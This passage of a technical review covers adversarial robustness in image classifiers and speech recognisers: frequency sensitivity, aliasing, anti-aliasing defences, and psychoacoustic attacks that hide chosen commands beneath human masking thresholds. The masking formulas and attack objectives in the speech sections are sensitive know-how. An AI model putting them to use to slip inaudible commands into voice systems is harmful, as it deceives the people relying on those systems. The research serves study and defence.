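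To test whether the architecture caused this pattern, the researchers reversed the frequency order of every image, so that coarse structure became fine detail and vice versa, and trained new networks on the reversed images. On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins largely reversed too. The same convolutional designs were now most sensitive to high frequencies, where the useful information had moved. The margins did not reverse exactly, so the architecture may still have had some influence. Reversing the order also moves the energy along with the information, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a wave's strength from the effect of the information it carries.

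In another experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed high-frequency information instead of moving it. They trained a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 images that contained only waves of up to about 8 cycles in each direction. The network became nearly insensitive to finer waves and still classified 89.7% of the original test images correctly. A network already trained on ordinary images could also lose its sensitivity to fine detail after a few more epochs on the filtered images. Narrow convolutional filters therefore do not force a network to respond to high frequencies.

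However, a network does not use every feature that separates the classes, because a feature's strength also affects whether the network learns it. In another artificial dataset, a small difference along one direction was enough to separate the classes with a straight boundary, while a much larger feature required a complicated, alternating boundary. Networks made almost no use of the small difference when it was below 0.2 and learned the complicated boundary, but they learned the straight one when the difference was above 0.5. Both kinds of network classified the test data perfectly.

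Adversarial training can change a network's margins in frequency bands where the training images barely changed. On CIFAR-10, the training perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies, but the margins grew most at high frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that small changes to the training images can hide some features from the network and so change its decision boundaries in unrelated directions.

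### How architecture and data combine

Neither the images nor the architecture is a sufficient explanation alone. Ortega Caro and colleagues found no difference between architectures on MNIST, which has little useful high-frequency information, so local convolutions do not make a network sensitive to fine detail if there is nothing to learn from it. But in their planted-pattern test, networks that learned from the same images and could represent the same linear classifiers scored 41% or 98% depending on the architecture. The images determine which frequencies are informative, and the architecture affects how faint a feature can be and still be learned.

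In *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset*, Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023) analyse a two-layer linear network with a filter as wide as the input, and assume that the images within each class are nearly identical. Under these assumptions, the network learns broad distinctions between classes before finer ones, in fairly sudden steps. For each distinction, it uses only the dominant frequencies of the pattern that separates the classes.

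In a simplified calculation, the weight on each wave is the product of two small factors. Early in training, each factor grows at a rate proportional to the other, so the weight grows exponentially, at a rate set by how strongly the wave correlates with the label. If one wave has twice the correlation of another, its weight will have grown 100-fold by the time the other's has grown tenfold. Once the stronger wave is enough to classify the images well, the error is small and the weaker wave's weight grows little. In photographs, the network usually learns the coarse waves first because they are much stronger.

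A local filter cannot select waves one at a time, because its few weights together determine how much it amplifies every wave in the image. A 3-by-3-pixel filter, for example, has only nine weights. Weak evidence spread over many fine waves can push these weights in the same direction, and stacking layers multiplies the amplification. This could explain why the deep local network learned a pattern that the others did not, though Ortega Caro and colleagues did not test this mechanism.

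Both explanations also assume that attacks exploit the frequencies a network has learned to use. In Ortega Caro and colleagues' linear networks, the spectra of the weights and the perturbations had a rank correlation of only 0.24 to 0.35. The sign step in L∞ attacks may explain part of the mismatch.

Basile, Karantzas and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias*, tested image by image whether the frequencies a network relies on are related to those that make attacks work. For each CIFAR-10 picture, they found one small set of frequencies that a ResNet-20 needed to give the right label, and another that kept an adversarial version effective. They recorded each set as a map of numbers between 0 and 1. The average cosine similarity between the two maps was about 0.49, but it varied widely between images. A measure that also detects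 nonlinear relationships gave correlations of at least 0.6. Some similarity is expected even between unrelated maps, because maps without negative numbers cannot have a negative cosine similarity, and maps that favour the same part of the spectrum look alike.

### Fine detail inside vision transformers

Transformers' lower-frequency attack spectra might also come from attention, the operation that exchanges information between patches. *Beyond Compression* (Kitessa and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2022 argument by Peihao Wang and colleagues that attention acts as a low-pass filter and progressively weakens high frequencies. Attention replaces each patch's list of numbers with a weighted average of the lists from all patches, which smooths out differences between them. If the weights were all equal, every patch would end up the same.

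But this smoothing acts on differences between patches, not on detail within them. If a 224-pixel image has 16-pixel patches, a fine wave of 56 cycles across the image repeats exactly four times in each patch. The patches are then identical, so averaging them leaves the wave intact. Attention can therefore be a low-pass operation across patches without making a network insensitive to fine detail in the image.

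Kitessa and Zhao measured how easily frequency information could be read from different layers of three trained transformers. They divided each image's spectrum into 12 bands and trained a linear model to predict each band's share of the energy from a layer's output. "Accessibility" is the correlation between the predicted and true shares on new images. The table gives averages over the bands for ImageNet photographs.

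| Stage | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Middle of the network | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Last block | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Final output | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Accessibility rose towards the middle of each network in every frequency band, including the highest, and then fell by a similar amount in all of them. If the networks had steadily filtered out fine detail, accessibility would have fallen first in the high-frequency bands. In DINOv2, the last step, which summarises the image in a single list of numbers, reduced accessibility further, mostly at low to middle frequencies.

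The low values at the first layer are partly a result of the method. That layer is linear, and the researchers averaged its output over the patches. Reversing the contrast of a wave reverses its effect on this averaged output but leaves its energy unchanged, so a linear model can hardly recover the energy from the output. The later layers are nonlinear and avoid this limitation.

Accessibility also differs from reliance and sensitivity. A layer may encode how much fine detail a picture contains, as a measure of sharpness would, without preserving the pattern itself or affecting the label. Kitessa and Zhao did not attack the models, so their results do not show which layers make transformers vulnerable. The results do suggest that information about fine detail reaches the later layers, so a lack of it probably does not explain why attacks on transformers use lower frequencies.

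## Aliasing caused by downsampling inside the network

Most convolutional networks shrink their internal images in several steps, so a 224-pixel photograph may end up as a 7 by 7 grid. If a layer discards samples without blurring first, a fine pattern can turn into a coarse one, and later layers may be unable to distinguish it from the real coarse structure of the scene. A network could then be sensitive to fine detail without having learned any feature that uses it.

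### How a fine wave becomes a coarse one

According to the sampling theorem, evenly spaced samples determine a signal only if all its frequencies are below half the sampling rate, the Nyquist frequency. With one sample per pixel, the limit is half a cycle per pixel. Keeping every second sample lowers it to a quarter of a cycle per pixel. Waves above the new limit fold back, each reappearing as far below the limit as it was above it.

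A wave of 7/16 cycles per sample, for example, folds back to 1/16:

| Sample | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave of 7/16 | 1 | −0.92 | 0.71 | −0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | −0.71 | 0.92 | −1 |
| Wave of 1/16 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0 | −0.38 | −0.71 | −0.92 | −1 |

The two waves have opposite signs at every odd-numbered sample and are identical at every even-numbered one. For sample 2n,

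$$\cos\left(2\pi\cdot\tfrac{7}{16}\cdot 2n\right)=\cos\left(2\pi n-\tfrac{2\pi n}{8}\right)=\cos\left(2\pi\cdot\tfrac{1}{16}\cdot 2n\right)$$

Across a 224-pixel image, cosine waves with 98 and 14 cycles have the same values at every even sample. A layer that keeps only the even samples therefore passes on the same numbers for both, so some of the finest detail in the image would become fairly coarse structure.

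The standard remedy is to blur before discarding samples. A blur with weights ¼, ½, ¼ multiplies a wave of frequency f by

$$\tfrac12\left(1+\cos 2\pi f\right)=\cos^2(\pi f)$$

The blur passes 3.8% of the wave at 7/16 cycles per sample and 96.2% of the wave at 1/16, so the false coarse wave is only about 1/25 as strong as a real one that started at the same strength. The blur works less well near the new limit. It still passes 35% of a wave at 0.3 cycles per sample, which folds back to 0.2, and it cuts a real wave at 0.2 to 65%. Longer filters are better at removing the waves that would fold back while keeping the real ones.

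### Strides, pooling and nonlinear steps

Networks usually shrink their internal images by strided convolution or max pooling. A convolution with a stride of 2 computes its output at every second position in each direction, which gives the same result as computing it at every position and discarding three quarters of the values. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small block.

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) illustrates the problem with the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max pooling over pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but if the signal moves by one sample, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. Zhang's solution is to take the maximum at every position, blur the result, and then discard samples, whereas ordinary max pooling combines the first and last steps. With the ¼, ½, ¼ blur, the two outputs become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer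 to each other.

In a linear system, one good blur at the start would be enough to prevent aliasing. But networks also have nonlinear steps, usually ReLUs, which set negative values to zero. A ReLU cuts off the troughs of a wave, which adds waves at two, four and higher even multiples of the original frequency. The one at double the frequency is 42% as strong as what remains of the original. Halving the resolution would not alias a wave of 3/16 cycles per sample, but it would alias the wave of 6/16 that a ReLU adds.

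Nonlinear steps can also make a network's output depend on the input's position, even after a properly filtered layer. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, blur a single spike with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keep every second value. The result is either (4, 4) or (1, 6, 1), depending on where the spike was. A linear layer that sums the values gives 8 in both cases, but a unit that responds only to values above 5 gives zero for the first and a positive number for the second.

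In the human eye, the optical blur described earlier comes before the cones sample the image. Therefore, at the centre of gaze, stripes too fine for the cones to resolve mostly fade to an even grey instead of turning into coarse stripes.

### One-pixel shifts

When an object moves in an image, the output of a convolution with a stride of 1 moves with it but otherwise stays the same. A network built from these convolutions that averages its last layer over all positions should therefore give the same label after the object moves. Downsampling removes this guarantee, so a simple test for aliasing is to shift an image slightly and check whether the label changes.

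Azulay and Weiss tested six ImageNet networks on 1,000 images each. When they moved the cropping window by one pixel, the predicted label changed for roughly 5% to 14% of images, depending on the network. When they shrank the picture, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, up to about 30% of labels changed. Nobody could see the difference, and the researchers had not searched for a shift that would change the label. Predictions from simple classifiers that used only the early layers changed less than 5% of the time, which suggests that the sensitivity builds up over repeated downsampling.

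Moving a picture by one pixel can change values at a sharp edge by far more than 8 brightness steps, the common limit for a small perturbation. Aliasing only partly explains the sensitivity to these shifts. Azulay and Weiss found almost no sensitivity for pictures that closely resembled the training images, so networks can learn to tolerate shifts, but mainly for typical photographs with the object large and central.

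Zhang added blurs of increasing width to a ResNet-50. The widest blur raised consistency, the share of images that kept their label after a shift, by 2.1 percentage points, while doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6. Accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which is surprising because blurring removes information. The error rate on corrupted images fell from 60.6% to 58.1%. For a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 without shifted images, consistency rose from 88.1% to as much as 98.1%.

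Azulay and Weiss then tested Zhang's ImageNet networks with the small pictures on a black background, and one-pixel shifts still changed about 15% of the labels. They attribute this to the nonlinear steps. A CIFAR-10 network without downsampling was perfectly consistent under shifts and about as accurate as a similar network with downsampling, but omitting downsampling requires too much computation for large images.

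### Whether networks learn to filter

An ordinary convolution could learn to blur its input before the network discards samples. Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, tested whether a trained ResNet-34 does this. When a layer keeps one sample in r along each direction, r² waves of the original image merge into each wave of the smaller one. They counted a frequency in the smaller image as aliased if a wave too fine for that image to represent contributed strongly to it. Across the seven points where the network shrinks its images, about half of the frequencies were aliased, and usually several waves had merged.

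The proportion was almost identical for images the network classified correctly and incorrectly, so aliasing does not necessarily do much harm. In another experiment, a ResNet-20 learned to distinguish 400 wave patterns with 99.2% accuracy, even though more than half of its internal frequencies were aliased. Ribeiro and Schön suggest that the network recovers the information from its many channels, the parallel internal images that different filters produce. For example, if one channel passes only fine waves and another only coarse ones, later layers can identify a folded wave by the channel it appears in.

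Some layers cannot learn to blur at all. Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, point out that a filter one pixel wide multiplies every frequency by the same amount. ResNets have such filters in their strided skip connections, the shortcuts that carry a copy of a layer's input past the next few layers while reducing its size. In an earlier paper, Vasconcelos, Larochelle and colleagues (2020), in *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks*, added a fixed three-pixel blur to different parts of a ResNet-50 and measured its ImageNet accuracy:

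| Layers with a blur after them | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.5% |
| Strided skip connections | 77.2% |
| Strided convolutions in the main path | 76.9% |
| Max pooling | 76.6% |
| First convolution (seven pixels wide) | 76.1% |
| All convolutions | 73.9% |

The blur helped most where the network could not have learned to blur on its own. Adding it after the first convolution, whose filters are already wide enough to blur, did harm, and adding it after every convolution did much more. This is good evidence that the benefit comes from preventing aliasing rather than from blurring in general. The researchers also tried discarding samples before the convolution instead of after it, which lets each filter cover a larger area. Accuracy was lower, so the larger area does not explain the gain.

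Adding blurs at all three strided locations modestly reduced the mean corruption error, from 71.4 to 70.0. Some of the better scores in the same paper come from data augmentation and smoother nonlinear steps. Blurring also cannot restore the information a stride discards. For networks trained on images shrunk to 84 pixels, a blur before the first convolution raised average accuracy over eight datasets from 75.3% to 77.0%, but removing that layer's stride raised it to 77.9%.

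### Aliasing as an explanation of adversarial examples

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, begin with a strided layer that measures horizontal changes in brightness. They add a fine pattern to a picture, changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness steps. The picture looks the same to them, but the layer's output is completely different because the stride mixes the fine pattern into the coarse structure. An attacker can change the output using the pixels that the stride keeps, and use the pixels it skips to make the change harder to see.

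This shows that an attack could exploit aliasing. To measure how much ordinary attacks depend on it, the researchers altered whole networks. They blurred before every stride and around max pooling, and temporarily enlarged the internal images before each ReLU to make room for the new frequencies it creates. They also shifted the input of each ReLU so that at least 60% of the values passed through. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20-step projected gradient descent (PGD), with perturbation limits in units of 1/255.

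| Defence | VGG-11, clean | Limit of 2 | Limit of 8 | ResNet-50, clean | Limit of 2 | Limit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 30.6% | 0.03% | 93.6% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Blur on the input only | 81.6% | 39.9% | 0.4% | 90.8% | 29.7% | 0.03% |
| Anti-aliasing throughout | 83.1% | 54.8% | 1.8% | 87.4% | 61.7% | 5.7% |
| Adversarial training | 75.4% | 64.7% | 29.9% | 83.6% | 74.7% | 42.1% |
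| Adversarial training with anti-aliasing | 77.6% | 67.2% | 28.9% | 83.0% | 74.2% | 39.5% |

Anti-aliasing helped much more against small perturbations than a low-pass filter on the input did. But at the usual limit of 8 steps, both gave almost no protection, and adding anti-aliasing to adversarial training slightly reduced robustness. If aliasing were the main reason attacks succeed, removing most of it should have improved robustness far more.

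Even the gain at 2 steps may not come entirely from reducing aliasing. The input-only defence used one blur, while the altered networks had many. The shifted ReLUs also make a network closer to linear, and on the ResNet-50, blurring without them was much less effective. A fairer control would put the same number of blurs where the network does not downsample. On TinyImageNet, a set of 64×64-pixel photographs, anti-aliasing raised the ResNet-50's accuracy at 2 steps from 4.0% to 21.8% but cut its clean accuracy from 66.6% to 48.5%.

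Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba report larger gains against L2 attacks for networks that combined anti-aliasing with adversarial training. On TinyImageNet, the ResNet-50's accuracy under a single-step L2 attack fell only from 56.3% to 54.4% when the limit on the size of the perturbation quadrupled. They argue that gradient masking is unlikely because every part of the network is differentiable, but a differentiable network can still have gradients that mislead an attacker. Accuracy that hardly changes with the attack's size is also a reason to try stronger attacks.

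A cleaner test removes the aliasing from downsampling and changes little else. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) had already proposed downsampling through the Fourier transform to make networks consistent under shifts. Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, applied a similar method to adversarial robustness. Their layer transforms each internal image, keeps only the waves that the smaller grid can represent, and transforms back. On CIFAR-10, this had the following effects on an ordinary ResNet-18 variant:

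| Measure | Ordinary downsampling | Frequency pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| Same label after a shift | 86.5% | 94.5% |
| Accuracy on common corruptions | 74.4% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD, limit of 1/255 | 7.2% | 10.0% |

The network became much more consistent under shifts but hardly more robust, even to changes of a single brightness step. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that removing aliasing is not enough by itself to make a network robust. Their layer does nothing about the frequencies that ReLUs create, which may be one reason Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba found a larger effect.

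The result is similar on ImageNet. Cutting a spectrum off sharply leaves ripples around edges, so Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, made the cutoff gradual. With perturbations limited to 1/255, a ResNet-50's accuracy under a strong version of PGD rose from 0.07% to 0.67%. Its accuracy on corrupted images rose from 40.8% to 50.8%, but the ordinary network used ready-made weights and the new one did not, so differences in training may account for some of this gain.

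Ribeiro and Schön also measured aliasing during attacks and found that it increased only slightly, which they took as a sign that it was not the main weakness. But their measure counts how many frequencies are aliased, and an attacker could change the content of those frequencies without raising the count. The low-frequency attacks on ImageNet described earlier are a stronger objection to the aliasing explanation. The last internal images of a ResNet-50 are 7 positions wide, so a wave of up to 3.5 cycles per image can pass every downsampling step without aliasing. Guo and colleagues' attack still succeeded on 56% of images when limited to such waves. The nonlinear steps may create finer waves from them, but the attack does not need to include a pattern above the Nyquist frequency.

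### Fast adversarial training

Frequency pooling has a much larger effect when combined with single-step adversarial training, a fast method that is prone to the collapse described earlier. Grabinski and colleagues observed that aliasing increased during this collapse, and compared several kinds of downsampling. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks.

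| Downsampling | Clean images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Ordinary, with training stopped early | 82.9% | 11.8% | 3.8% |
| Zhang's blur | 86.2% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Frequency pooling | 84.8% | 38.4% | 36.7% |

Training with PGD also avoids the collapse, but it requires many more calculations. It took 115 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 35 for frequency pooling. Frequency pooling therefore provides most of the usual benefit of adversarial training with much less computation.

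Most of the rise from 0% to 36.7% comes from preventing a training failure. On CIFAR-100, where ordinary single-step training did not collapse, frequency pooling raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 11.1% to 15.4%. In the 2023 experiments, a ResNet-18 variant that trained successfully with ordinary downsampling scored 32.5% under PGD, and the improved pooling raised this to 33.2%. The GradAlign penalty described earlier also prevents the collapse, without any filtering.

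Frequency pooling does not always prevent it either. A wider network with frequency pooling averaged 29.7% accuracy under PGD over three runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points, which suggests that at least one run went badly. The version with a gradual cutoff averaged 37.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

Perturbations against the network with frequency pooling changed the image's overall structure more, while those against the collapsed network were mainly fine patterns. Blurring a network's input also shifts attacks away from fine patterns and toward overall structure.

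Researchers also disagree about which layers need anti-aliasing. *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function* (2021) reports that deeper layers contain more high-frequency energy, and uses stronger blurs there. In Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's experiments, anti-aliasing the first two or three of a network's five blocks usually gave most of the robustness. The two studies have different aims, and a deep layer may alias heavily without giving an attacker much additional control.

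### Patch embedding in transformers

Vision transformers have few downsampling layers, but their first step downsamples heavily. It turns each image patch into a list of numbers, which is equivalent to a convolution with a stride equal to the patch width. With 16-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image becomes a 14-by-14 grid, which can represent at most 7 cycles across the image.

Filtering out detail too fine for the patch spacing would remove most of the detail in the image. It isn't needed to keep information, because each patch has many channels. ViT-B/16, for example, turns the 768 colour values in a patch into 768 numbers, so its first layer can in principle keep everything. But these numbers change in complicated ways when the image moves relative to the patches.

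Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, replaced the single large downsampling step with several smaller ones, each with a low-pass filter, and modified the nonlinear steps to reduce aliasing. They also had to change the attention mechanism, because ordinary attention compares individual patches, whose contents change when the image moves by less than a patch. Their version compares channels by summing over all positions, and shifting the image doesn't change these sums.

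For the smallest model tested, the share of ImageNet pictures that kept the same label after a random shift rose from 83.7% to 99.2%, while accuracy stayed at about 70%. Accuracy under the worst shift an adversary could choose from a fixed set of whole-pixel shifts rose from 50.9% to 69.9%. In these tests, pixels that left one side of the picture reappeared on the other. The adversary could only move the picture, so the tests did not measure robustness to attacks that change pixel values.

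Large current models are sensitive to the patch grid too. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, had DINOv2 and DINOv3 models label every pixel of a picture with the grid in four different positions, then averaged the predictions. On a standard collection of scenes, averaging raised the usual accuracy score from 43.8 to 45.2 for DINOv2 and from 48.8 to 49.6 for DINOv3. On street scenes, DINOv3 gained 0.6 points, but averaging over ordinary whole-pixel shifts also gave a gain of 0.3. The position of the grid therefore has a small effect on average, and correcting for it this way takes four times the computation.

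### Resizing before the model

Aliasing can also happen before an image reaches the network, because most systems first shrink large photographs to a fixed size. If the resizing software picks pixels without averaging enough of their neighbours, fine patterns in the original become coarse patterns in the small copy. The model may then receive content that a person looking at the original did not see.

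Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba cite earlier work on attacks that exploit aliasing during image resizing. These attacks target the resizing method, so they do not depend on the classifier, and making the classifier more robust does not address the cause. Resizing software can prevent most of this aliasing by first blurring the image in proportion to the reduction in size. Checking what a model received requires looking at the resized copy, not the original photograph.

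## Inaudible changes that mislead speech recognition

Speech recognition provides a second test of the idea that models respond to things people cannot perceive. An attacker can alter a recording so that a speech recogniser transcribes it differently, although it sounds the same to people. Hearing has a practical advantage over vision here because engineers who compress music have long needed to predict which parts of a recording nobody will miss. Speech researchers can therefore limit an attack with a model of hearing instead of limiting the size of the change. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) points out that size limits correlate poorly with what people can hear.

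### Three ways a sound can go unheard

Even in a silent room, people cannot hear a sound below a certain level, called the threshold in quiet. This threshold is lowest at around 3 to 4 kHz (thousands of cycles per second) and much higher at very low and very high frequencies.

A louder sound can also hide one that would be audible by itself. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, describe two kinds of this effect, called masking. In frequency masking, a loud sound hides weaker ones at nearby frequencies. In temporal masking, it hides weaker sounds of the same frequency for up to a few hundred milliseconds afterwards and, to a lesser extent, just before it starts.

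A sound can also be inaudible because it lies outside the range of human hearing, which is roughly 20 Hz to 20 kHz. Many recognisers use audio sampled 16,000 times per second. Such a recording can only represent frequencies up to 8 kHz, its Nyquist frequency, so it cannot contain ultrasound. An inaudible change to it must be faint, masked or below roughly 20 Hz.

A louder sound can mask a quieter one nearby at almost any frequency. Attacks that use masking therefore test whether models respond to sounds people cannot hear, but not whether the models depend on high frequencies in particular.

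### How to calculate a masking threshold

An MP3 encoder saves space by storing some frequencies less precisely. This adds noise, so the encoder puts the noise where the music will mask it. For each short stretch of the recording, it calculates a masking threshold at each frequency, the level below which people should not hear an added sound. Levels are in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a tenfold increase in power.

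The calculation uses the Bark scale, which divides the main range of hearing into 24 critical bands, similar to those Fletcher inferred from masking tones with noise. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, convert a frequency f in hertz to Barks with

$$b(f)=13\arctan\left(\frac{0.76f}{1000}\right)+3.5\arctan\left(\left(\frac{f}{7500}\right)^2\right)$$

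They then calculate the threshold in three steps:

1. Find the maskers. These are peaks in the spectrum that exceed the threshold in quiet and are the strongest sounds within half a Bark.
2. Calculate the threshold that each masker creates around it. For a masker of level P at position b_m, the threshold at position b is

$$T(b)=P-6.025-0.275\,b_m+SF(b-b_m)$$

3. Add the powers of these thresholds to that of the threshold in quiet. The sum is the global threshold.

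The spreading function SF describes how masking weakens with distance in frequency from the masker. It falls by 27 dB per Bark below the masker's frequency. Above that frequency, it falls less steeply for loud maskers, by 27 − 0.37(P − 40) dB per Bark when the masker's level P is over 40 dB.

Suppose the only masker is a 1 kHz tone at 60 dB. The formulas give these thresholds in dB:

| Frequency | Distance from the tone (Bark) | In quiet | From the tone | Global |
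|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Hz | −3.8 | 6.3 | −50.3 | 6.3 |
| 800 Hz | −1.4 | 4.2 | 14.7 | 15.0 |
| 1,000 Hz | 0 | 3.4 | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| 1,200 Hz | 1.2 | 2.7 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| 1,500 Hz | 2.7 | 1.7 | −1.1 | 3.5 |
| 2,000 Hz | 4.6 | −0.3 | −38.4 | −0.3 |

With the first tone (the masker) playing, a person would not hear a second tone of 25 dB at 1,200 Hz, although it has about 170 times the power needed to hear it in quiet. A 25 dB tone at 2,000 Hz would be easy to hear. Raising the masker to 80 dB would raise the hearing threshold at 2,000 Hz to about 16 dB but leave it unchanged at 500 Hz, because masking spreads mainly to higher frequencies.

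Sound levels depend on the playback volume, which nobody knows in advance. Qin and colleagues assume that the strongest part of a recording is at 96 dB. Turning up the volume can raise a sound above the threshold in quiet and make it audible. Masking is less sensitive to volume because the masker gets louder too.

### Hiding a sentence under the threshold

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, attacked Kaldi, an open-source recogniser that combines a neural network with an older statistical model of word sequences. Their attack changes a recording step by step until Kaldi outputs a sentence the attacker chose. At each time t and frequency k, it tries to keep the level D of the change within

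$$D(t,k)\le H(t,k)+\lambda$$

where H is the masking threshold and λ is a tolerance in dB. Given enough steps, the attack produced the exact sentence for 98% of speech recordings with a tolerance of 40 dB. The lowest success rate, for music with no tolerance, was 91%.

Some of the changes exceeded the hearing threshold even when the attack was set to allow no tolerance, because altering one frequency also affects its neighbours. In speech, the changes exceeded the threshold by an average of 3.1 dB over all times and frequencies, compared with 10.1 dB for an attack that did not account for human hearing.

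Schönherr and colleagues asked 22 people to transcribe original and altered recordings. The word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct text) was 12.6% for both, and nobody could make out the hidden sentence. In a second study, 27 people compared versions of the same recording and usually rated the altered ones below the original. So listeners often noticed a loss of quality but did not hear a command.

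Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a recogniser that uses a neural network from start to finish. To alter a recording x by δ so that the output becomes the sentence y, they minimised

$$\ell=\ell_{\text{net}}\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)+\alpha\,\ell_\theta(x,\delta)$$

The first term falls as the output f approaches y. The second measures how far the change rises above the masking threshold, and α balances the two. The attack made Lingvo output the attackers' sentences for all 1,000 audiobook clips tested, while Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered clips without a mistake.

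The researchers also tested an earlier attack that limited only the largest change to any sample. They excluded three of the 80 listening-test participants for failing simple checks.

| Answer | Unaltered clip | Attack under the masking threshold | Earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This clip contains noise" | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| "This clip is identical to the original" | 85% | 76% | 24% |

When asked which of two clips sounded more natural, people chose the original over the masked attack 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the changes were slightly audible in a direct comparison. The question about noise is closer to a real attack, because a victim would not have the original for comparison.

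None of these examples worked when the researchers simulated room echoes. They made other versions that worked about half the time in simulated rooms, but 83% of listeners heard noise in them, compared with 6% for clean recordings.

Both attacks also required full access to the recogniser. *Disappeared Command* (Xu, Zhu and Yang, 2022) argues that very small changes exploit the boundaries of one model and miss the features that other models use to recognise the command. Its attack used audio that kept the essential sound of the command, and this fooled commercial speech services 82% of the time. Adding music chosen to mask the command lowered the success rate to 69%, and most volunteers could not clearly make out the command. This suggests that the hidden sentences in the white-box attacks depended partly on weaknesses of a particular model, and less on inaudible features that recognisers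 share.

### Whether recognisers rely on inaudible sound

A successful attack shows that a recogniser is sensitive to masked sounds, but not that it gets useful information from them. To test whether Kaldi relies on these sounds, Eisenhofer and colleagues deleted everything below the masking threshold and measured the recogniser's word error rate.

| Training recordings | Tested on ordinary recordings | Tested with inaudible parts removed |
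|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.9% | 8.7% |
| Inaudible parts removed | 6.2% | 6.5% |

Removing sounds that people should not be able to hear raised the ordinary recogniser's error rate by 2.8 percentage points. A recogniser trained on filtered recordings made far fewer mistakes on such recordings, so lost information explains only about 0.6 percentage points of the increase. Jo and Bengio's image classifiers showed the same pattern when fine detail was missing, though their accuracy fell much more than the speech recogniser's.

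Some of the remaining 2.2 points may come from unfamiliar input. Kaldi uses the logarithm of each frequency's strength, so deleting a frequency can produce an extreme value that ordinary speech rarely contains. Replacing masked sounds with other masked sounds would avoid this problem.

In *Catch Me If You Can*, Wu and Rajan (2022) either deleted masked components or raised them to the threshold, and tested both methods on three speech recognisers, including Google's. Each method changed one or more words in the transcripts of at least 80% of recordings.

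They did not test the recordings on listeners. When they altered whole recordings, the results scored about 3.1 to 3.2 on an automatic quality scale from −0.5 to 4.5, only just above the 3.0 that counts as good. Some of the changes may therefore have been audible, so the success rates are weaker evidence about inaudible changes than they appear to be.

### Removing what people cannot hear

An obvious defence against attacks that use inaudible sounds is to remove those sounds before recognition. Schönherr and colleagues tried this by compressing their altered recordings as MP3s, which garbled the hidden sentence but did not restore the original. They expected that training a recogniser on MP3s would only shift its weakness to audible sounds.

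Eisenhofer and colleagues accepted that attacks would still succeed and designed their defence, Dompteur, to make them audible. Dompteur deletes everything weaker than the masking threshold plus a margin Φ, and everything outside 200 to 7,000 Hz. They retrained Kaldi on the filtered recordings, then attacked it with full knowledge of the filter and no limit on the size of the change. The last column below shows how far the speech exceeded the added noise, so a negative value means the noise was stronger.

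| System and attack | Successful attacks, out of 50 | Speech minus noise |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, no attempt to hide the change | 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Kaldi, change hidden by masking | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 dB | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 dB | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 dB | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 dB | 0 | – |

With the defence, attackers had to add much more noise as the margin grew. Accuracy fell modestly, with the word error rate on clean speech rising from 6.1% with no margin to 7.8% at 14 dB.

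However, most of the benefit came from deleting sounds that people can hear. With no margin, Dompteur removed only what the hearing model counts as inaudible, and every attack succeeded with noise just 2.4 dB stronger than in an unhidden attack on Kaldi. When the original recording was music, these attacks on Dompteur needed even less noise than unhidden attacks on Kaldi. The paper's main result, a 24 dB increase in noise, compares hidden attacks on Kaldi with the only two attacks that succeeded against Dompteur at a margin of 12 dB.

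A listening test with 355 people supports the claim that the attacks became audible. Eisenhofer and colleagues report that listeners could easily distinguish attacks on Dompteur from clean recordings and from hidden attacks on Kaldi. The very large statistical effect is less informative, because each comparison also included the untouched original and a deliberately noisier version, and these two would have produced a large difference anyway.

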